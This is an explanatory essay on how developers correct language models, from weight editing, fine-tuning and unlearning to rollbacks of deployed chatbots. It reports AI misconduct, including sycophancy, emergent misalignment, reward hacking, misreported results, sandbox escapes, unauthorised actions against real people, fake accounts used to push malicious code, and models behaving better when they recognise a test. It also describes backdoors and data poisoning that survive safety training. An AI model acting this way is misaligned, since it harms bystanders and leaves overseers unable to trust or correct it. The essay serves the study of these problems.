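By 5,000 edits, all four models had fallen to chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions, much as repairs to a crowded part of a chip use up the spare cells and the room for wires. GPT-J's recovery does not fit this explanation, and they say it could be the result of a flaw in the evaluation.

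General ability also declined, with Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed on two newer designs, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, even with 2,000 edits, probably because their MLPs are arranged differently from those in the models Fang and colleagues wrote the method for.

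Even the good results at 2,000 edits may be too favourable. The edited models often generated incoherent text, although they assigned high probabilities to the new answers. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the original code for generating text, but working around it did not fix the edited models. They could not tell whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the editing.

### Editing behaviour rather than facts

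Developers often want to correct how a model behaves, for example if it gives dangerous advice. Such a correction is harder to express as an edit, because ROME and its successors need a subject to take the key from. *CounterMoral* (2026) adapts ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. It tests this mainly on GPT-2 XL, with a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B.

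A judgement about one action has much the same form as a fact about one subject, but a general tendency to flatter users does not. Flattery can appear in a conversation about anything, so no single phrase could serve as its key. The ROME and MEMIT papers study only facts that link a subject to an object, not logical, spatial or mathematical knowledge, and limit their claims accordingly.

Edits to facts can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Suresh and Hariharan tested Llama 3 8B on XSTest, which mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model's score stayed stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although none of the edits concerned refusals.

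### Time, compute and use in products

A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor, compared with one to two weeks for an ion beam edit. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report 29 minutes with fine-tuning, 7.4 hours with MEMIT (2.7 seconds per fact) and 12.3 hours with ROME. GPT-J fitted on a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, while the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX needed two processors.

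These times do not include checking the result. A developer would have to test the edited fact, its consequences, similar facts and the model's general abilities, and repeat much of this after each batch. Checking the edit of a single ferry time would probably take far longer than making it.

Meng and colleagues, who designed ROME, described it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and said they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. They were more hopeful about MEMIT, which they thought might help keep search models up to date with the news.

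Two papers from 2026 are closer to the earlier caution. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* proposes a remedy for the damage from repeated edits and describes it as "intended solely for controlled research settings". *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* recommends verification, monitoring and oversight for any real deployment.

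The experiments with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit used research copies of models with freely available weights. They are not evidence that any developer corrects a deployed product this way, though a company that did might not announce it.

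## Experiments on fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning needs only examples of good answers, because training computes a small change to every weight. Unlike ROME, it can therefore also correct general tendencies such as flattery.

### One small step at a time

Training starts from a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on an example is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of the loss shows how fast it would rise if each weight increased slightly. The training procedure moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

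new weight = old weight − *η* × gradient

The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats the calculation with the next batch of examples.

The three ferries from the previous section show how this can go wrong. Their layer turned a key of two numbers into support for 22:00 and for 21:00. Suppose the model, as is usual, makes the probability of each time proportional to *e* raised to the power of its support. The table shows two steps of training on the island ferry alone, with *η* = 0.5.

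| Ferry and correct time | Probability of the correct time before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island, 21:00 | 27% | 43% | 57% |
| Lake, 21:00 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| River, 22:00 | 55% | 40% | 30% |

The first step makes the river ferry's answer wrong before the second step corrects the island ferry's answer. The keys of the two ferries overlap, as with ROME.

A developer would normally include the other ferries in the training examples, so that errors on them also raise the loss. That would fail in this tiny layer because the river ferry's key is a mixture of the other two keys. If those two ferries both get 21:00, the river ferry must too.

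### Adding an adapter

Full fine-tuning produces a new file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training a much smaller addition instead. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, they keep *W* fixed and train two thin matrices: *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns. For an input *x*, the layer's output changes from *Wx* to

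*Wx* + *BAx*.

The number *r* is the adapter's rank. A ROME edit adds one column multiplied by one row. An adapter of rank 8 adds eight such products, which come from training rather than from a formula. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix width and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. *B* and *A* have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4% of the full matrix.

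Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran 25% faster. The file they had to save shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company could store one copy of the model and 100 adapters in about 354 gigabytes, while 100 fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes.

A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it by replacing *W* with *W* + *BA*, which avoids extra calculation at every request. The choice affects how to get the old model back:

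| Change | Way back to the old model |
|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Remove the adapter |
| Merged adapter | Subtract *BA*, which may leave tiny rounding errors, or restore the old checkpoint |
| Full fine-tune | Restore the old checkpoint |
| Further training on top of a merged adapter | Restore the checkpoint from before the merge |

In the last case, as with a series of ROME edits, a developer who wants to keep the later changes has to repeat them on the restored checkpoint.

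Removing an adapter removes all of its effects on the model. If an adapter corrects the ferry time to 21:00 but also makes the model rude, the developer cannot remove it to fix the rudeness without losing the correction.

### What the model forgets

Forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills during training. Average scores can hide it, since a model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others gets the same score as before. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) instead counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards.

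Some of these changes are due to luck, because a model can guess on a multiple-choice test. Harmon and colleagues estimate that lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions, where *a* is the fraction answered correctly before training and *k* is the number of options per question. They multiply this by the share of wrong answers after training to estimate what share of questions would change from right to wrong by chance. With four options and a score of 80% both before and after, that is 0.2/3 × 0.2, or 1.3% of questions. If 5% actually changed from right to wrong, about 3.7% would be real forgetting, even though the average score stayed the same.

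Across almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics often improved. Most earlier research reported more severe forgetting. Some of the lost answers may still be in the model. After extra training on code, for example, a model might say who was president of the United States and then carry on writing code, which made its answer hard to extract.

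*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of side effects in seven models with up to 80 billion weights. The largest model's scores for knowledge and for following instructions rose by 0.4% and 0.7% after training on legal material, but its score for handling other languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed this decline.

The damage also depends on the kind of training. Thede and colleagues saw more damage when models learned to imitate example answers than when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion weights kept more of its earlier abilities under reinforcement learning than under imitation, but learned the new task more slowly.

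Adapters usually cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on programming instructions scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with an adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the difference almost disappeared. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a larger difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematics with full fine-tuning cut a 14-billion-weight model's reasoning score from 0.458 to 0.222, while a model with an adapter scored 0.467. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), an adapter that taught an 8-billion-weight model a specialised programming language lowered its scores on three general tests by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

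*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), by contrast, found more forgetting with an adapter than with full fine-tuning. Training on clinical guidelines lowered scores on unrelated tests by an average of 6.0 points with an adapter and 1.9 with full fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary web text into the full fine-tune reduced the drop to 1.4 points, but this did not help with a larger set of training material. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters can forget more when the learning rate is high. An adapter has few numbers to train, but its update *BA* is the same size as the weight matrix *W* and can change every entry in *W*.

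### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

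To find out why fine-tuning on bad advice also led to bad answers on other subjects, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors before and after training. One pattern that grew stronger was most active in text that quoted morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one, which gives bad answers on other subjects too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four open-weight models and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal by adjusting those patterns.

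Wang and colleagues needed surprisingly little training to reverse the misalignment. After 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

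In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried a longer repair on a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, training it further on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the prompts to resemble the original coding tasks, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, compared with zero for a model never trained on the insecure code.

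Mixing good examples in with the bad ones hid much more of the misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the reworded prompts but less than 0.4% of the ordinary ones, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have thought the model was fine.

### Removed or only hidden

A developer who trains a model to stop giving an answer cannot tell by looking at the weights whether the information is gone, whereas a chip engineer who cuts a wire can see the gap.

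Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Let *θ* be the original weights, *U*(*θ*) the weights after an attempt to remove a fact, and *Y* the correct answer, treated as unknown. The attempt succeeds only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, even someone who could read the new weights perfectly would do no better than guess.

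Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use a test. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget the ferry times for five islands, and a tester then teaches it four of them again. The fifth time can't be worked out from those four. If the model now gives it correctly, the information must still have been in its weights.

The test used Llama 3 8B and facts such as the years of historical events. The models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same extra training. This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right, but it is still strong evidence that the methods mostly hid the facts.

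Hidden facts can also return by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors, then trained it on harmless questions. Questions about the same authors brought back few of the names, but questions about other authors brought back many more if they had the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones. A company that customises a corrected model could therefore undo the correction without knowing it. Rewording the material in many ways before the model unlearned it made relearning less likely.

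*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that when erased concepts returned after unrelated training, the training had mostly moved the weights back in the direction they had come from, which may explain why the concepts returned.

### Backdoors and diluted data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In 2024, an experiment called *Sleeper Agents* planted backdoors in language models. These backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that bad documents making up 0.1% of the pre-training data could have effects that outlasted later safety training. *Agentic Backdoors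 via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that backdoors survived clean later training, more often in larger models.

Other attempts to remove backdoors have worked better. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), safety training made a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-weight model almost completely ineffective. Clean training on pairs of better and worse answers did the same in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). These experiments measure whether the trigger still works, so they do not show whether the backdoor remains in the weights.

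*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding good training examples to dilute a few suspected bad ones can make matters worse.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, one copy of a model had instructions to answer in German but wrote only lists of numbers, all requested by a user called Michael. Earlier research had shown that a second copy can learn to answer in German from such lists, even though they contain no German. Training a second copy on 5,000 of these lists had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 normal lists written for other users, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

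Their explanation is that the first set always paired the number lists with the name, so training could link German to either. Linking it to the lists took a smaller change. The normal lists ruled out that link, which left only the name.

The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. A model trained only on examples of cheating at tasks, with instructions that invited the cheating, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under those instructions. When the training data also included honest answers to similar tasks under ordinary instructions, that rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under ordinary instructions stayed close to the untrained model's.

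Clarke and colleagues designed these datasets to study the effect, and most of the experiments used adapters on two small models. Good data on unrelated subjects usually had little or no such effect. Still, the results show that a developer cannot always judge a batch of training data by testing it on its own.

### Retraining on filtered data

If a model never learns something, later training cannot uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. A simple search flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. In one version they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In another, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

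The filtered models did much worse on questions about the unwanted subject and about as well as before on others. They also resisted attempts to teach them the subject through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer are enough to undo earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened the effect of the best existing method but made no difference to the filtered models.

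The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Combining filtering with a second safeguard helped, but no model resisted an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

Filtering can remove knowledge but cannot correct it. If a developer removed every page that gave 22:00 for the island ferry, the model might be unable to give any time, so the training data would also have to include the correct one. Adding false information seems an unreliable way to displace true information. When O'Brien and colleagues tried this with invented biology documents, the models' scores on the unwanted subject often rose.

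Retraining also puts the rest of the model at risk. An all-layer respin keeps the old design except for the correction, but changing the data alters the whole course of training, so practically every weight ends up different. The developer then has to repeat the post-training.

O'Brien and colleagues compared average scores, which could hide the loss of individual facts. Nobody in these experiments compared a retrained model's individual answers with those of the model it replaced. The counts by Harmon and colleagues are the closest evidence, but they come from models whose training started from their old weights. A model retrained from scratch could differ more.

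Even repeating the same training can give a different result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The data included examples that could give the model an unwanted persona, along with an instruction meant to prevent this. The precaution worked in nine of the ten models when they were given no special instructions. But under one differently worded instruction, some of the nine never adopted the persona, while others adopted it in up to 90% of their answers.

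### Results from small models

Many of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. But emergent misalignment occurred in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had offered as products. Dubiński and colleagues also found the conditional form in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model.

How model size affects forgetting is unclear. Harmon and colleagues generally saw less forgetting in larger models, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent pattern in models of up to 80 billion weights. Thede and colleagues also measured changes in style and reliability, which may not depend on size the way knowledge does.

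The successful removal of backdoors is less likely to carry over. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that earlier research found safety training most effective in smaller models. Hu and colleagues' largest model had only 4 billion weights, but the trend they found is consistent with this.

Filtering might also work less well at a larger scale, because a more capable model could perhaps work out some of the missing biology from the textbooks and papers that remain. O'Brien and colleagues' models were too weak to test this.

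### What training and testing cost

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the cost of a training run as

cost = *C* / (*F* × *u* × 3,600) × price per processor-hour,

where *C* is the number of calculations, *F* is the most that one processor can do per second, and *u* is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-weight model on 550 billion tokens, so *C* is about 2.3 × 10²². With Epoch AI's figure of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for *F*, and assuming that *u* is 40% and a processor costs $3 an hour, the run would take 16,000 processor-hours and cost about $48,000.

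The table compares this with other changes at the same hourly price. The Olmo 3 figures use the training times that Ettinger and colleagues published.

| Change | Time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter or full fine-tune of a 6.9-billion-weight model | 17 hours on 2 processors | $100 |
| Retraining that model | 8 days on 80 processors | $48,000 |
| Retraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, without post-training | 47 days on up to 1,024 processors | up to $3.5 million |
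| Repeating the most expensive training run | weeks or months | hundreds of millions of dollars |

The last figure comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The record cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. In an older study, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That study also included the cost of research staff, which made up 29–49% of development costs.

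Repeating a training run should cost much less than developing the model did. CIO's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Much of the rest paid for experiments and training data, and a developer would not have to pay for all of that again.

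Public prices for fine-tuning the largest models are scarce. In the table, fine-tuning costs about 0.2% as much as retraining. At that ratio, fine-tuning a model that cost $300 million to train would cost about $600,000, a little less than the rough estimate for one leading-edge mask. A correction that needed only a few hundred examples would be far cheaper.

None of these figures includes testing. Thede and colleagues assembled tests from 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 samples in total. They ran each model three times, which makes about 58,000 answers per model to score. Software and other AI models can do most of the scoring, but if a person checked 1% of the answers at two minutes each, it would take 19 hours, longer than the 17-hour fine-tune.

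Rare faults take even more tests to detect. Dubiński and colleagues reported misaligned answers at a rate of 0.41% on prompts that resembled the insecure coding tasks. At that rate, a tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. With ordinary questions, at a tenth of that rate, the tester would need more than 7,000.

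## Corrections to AI systems already in use

A tester may need more than 7,000 answers to catch one example of a rare fault. Users of a chatbot in service see that many very quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had asked only one question a week, ChatGPT would have produced 7,000 answers about every nine seconds. Users can therefore quickly find a fault that the developer's tests missed, but by then it has reached the public.

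### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by Friday all users had it. The new version flattered users, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI later said the update had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

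According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The flattering version was therefore in at least partial use for about five days, the last two of which were spent on the repair.

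The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

In reinforcement learning, the training procedure scores each answer on several signals and adds up the scores. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while two new signals each give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The flattering answer then has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.6.

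| Share of each signal in the total | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Main signal 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.56 | 0.60 |

A developer who tried each of the two new signals alone would see the candid answer score higher, but training with both together would favour flattery.

OpenAI had three chances to notice the sycophancy before it released the update. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive.

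The user trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the update. The factory test of the heater chip has a similar flaw, since its expected answers come from the mistaken design. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the ratings are good.

Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement thin but likened the longer one to a good engineering report on a service outage. The longer statement is candid about the testing but gives no figures for how often the model flattered people before the update, during it or after the rollback. The restored version probably still flattered people to some extent. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and after the rollback it kept working on training and instructions to reduce the problem.

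### Three faults in Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally brought back some outdated instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any provocation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed that morning and switched the replies off once the update had been live for 16 hours.

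To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed, much as a chip engineer forces one input to a fixed value to see whether a fault disappears. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. These lines led Grok to join in when a thread already contained hate speech.

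xAI removed the old code, restructured the system around the model and published the new instructions. It explained all this late on Friday 11 July. Its account mentions no change to the weights, so the model was probably still able to produce such replies under other instructions. Musk had complained that Grok was too compliant with its users, and a new system prompt may only partly cure that.

This was at least the third such fault in six months. In February, users found a line in Grok's public instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer said that a new employee had added the line and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). In May, after an unauthorised change, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about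 a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours.

All three corrections were fast because instructions are ordinary text, which anyone with access can rewrite in minutes. The February and May faults got in the same way. A formal procedure like the one for changing a frozen chip design might have prevented both.

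### Replacing Claude Mythos 5

When no earlier version is both free of the fault and good enough to use, the developer may have to wait for a successor. Anthropic offers its most capable Claude model in two forms. Fable has strong filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations, has fewer filters.

When Anthropic released version 5 in June 2026, it already knew that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

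UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left them connected to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model created fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

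Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The filters that protect ordinary users were off, so the figure does not apply to Fable. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This restriction protects bystanders during tests but does not change Mythos 5.

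Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic had tested its models in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software) that it had weakened so that a model could get out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Claude Opus 5.5, a smaller model released in September, did so in 3.3%.

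The models did not improve steadily from one version to the next. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, the version in between, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident minor, but also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

Replacing a model with its successor also changes much more than a correction needs to. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models are cheaper than version 5.1, write up to 30% faster and are better at coding, reasoning and vision. Customers who wanted only the safer behaviour also got these other changes and any new faults.

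### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Unlike an AND gate, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from the model recognising tests and behaving well in them.

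Let *s* be the share of scenarios that the model treats as a test, *a* its rate of misconduct in those, and *u* its rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so *a* = 0. With a measured rate of 3.1%, this gives *u* = 3.1% / (1 − *s*):

| Share of scenarios recognised as tests | Rate of misconduct in the rest |
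|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 92% | 39% |

Recognition could account for the whole improvement over Mythos 5 only if the new model had recognized at least 92% of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them.

The 43% comes from a different set of tests, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness had affected a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The share could be quite different in the sandbox, where an obvious weakness might look like a trap. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness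 affected a choice but does not estimate how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

An outside experiment gives a first idea of how much a model's cheating changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an easy way to cheat, then repeated it with a line added at the top stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

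If recognising a test reduced misconduct in Anthropic's sandbox by the same factor, and Mythos 5.2 had recognised every scenario, its misconduct rate without that knowledge would be about 15%, five times the reported figure but less than half of Mythos 5's. The estimate is rough because it applies a result about cheating in one task to a different kind of misconduct, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

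peralice also warns that low scores on such tests can mislead in another way. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments that offered an obvious opportunity. But in some runs that looked honest at first, it had misreported the numbers used in its own code, and on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system it exploited the flaw. On these less recognisable kinds of cheating, it seemed about as bad as Opus 5.5.

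Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, put models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. A newer model mentioned that it might be in a test less often than an older one, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked. Counting such mentions is therefore not enough to establish whether a model can recognise a test.

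Specialists disagree about how much has improved. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI explain the better conduct of newer Claude models differently, one by training and the other by the models' awareness of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026) read the documentation for version 5.2 and, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

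The fall in the sandbox figure probably reflects a real improvement, but the rate in ordinary use could be several times 3.1%. Logs of ordinary use would be better evidence than another test, provided the developer can search them well enough to find rare misconduct.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer that hosts its own model can also switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown complete by the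 next day.

Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a possible way around the filters that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

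Both models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) treats the episode as part of what has become a licensing system in practice, under a government framework that no outsider has been able to read.

Withdrawing a hosted model affects every user at once and requires no knowledge of what is wrong with the weights. But it repairs nothing, and it removes the model's good uses along with the bad one. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, so the withdrawal was also a forced rollback for anyone who had moved to the newer models. It did not fix the fault that UK AISI made public on 4 August, a month after Mythos 5 returned to service.

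### Cases without a comparison group

The GPT-4o and Grok faults were easy to notice because they appeared in front of millions of people. Other faults stay hidden for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times that Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured.

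Anthropic found three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a batch of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and no further cases of similar severity turned up. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, far longer than the whole GPT-4o episode from release to rollback.

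The well-known cases therefore probably make detection look faster than it usually is. They may also make correction look easier, because a company has more reason to publish a detailed account of a fault it fixed in two days than of one it has not managed to fix.

The cases also cannot show which part of a correction was effective. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on Sunday and began replacing the model on Monday. It could have separated the two effects by keeping a random group of users on the flattering version with the new instructions for a few more days and comparing their conversations with everyone else's. It had a reason not to, since it believed that the version was harming people. xAI similarly switched off the replies, removed code and rewrote the instructions within days. The successors to Mythos 5 differ from it in many ways besides their behavior in a sandbox.

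These cases show that a developer can replace a model used by hundreds of millions of people in about a day. The success rate is unknown because nobody has counted the failed attempts.

### What users lose in a rollback

OpenAI's rollback removed the flattery, but it also removed whatever the update had gained from its work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single model. Once they are combined, it can't remove just one from the weights, so it has to restore the whole earlier model and train again without the faulty part. As the experiments on fine-tuning show, this new training can also have side effects.

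Smaller updates would reduce this loss. If OpenAI had released the three changes a week apart, it could have rolled back the last one and kept the first two. But it would have needed three rounds of testing, and ChatGPT would have changed for its users three times.

Some users prefer the version that the developer considers faulty. Ordinary customers who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked it on the whole. After xAI corrected Grok, some users on X, whom Engadget described as trolls, called for "MechaHitler" to return. A developer that judges a correction by its popularity could restore the fault.

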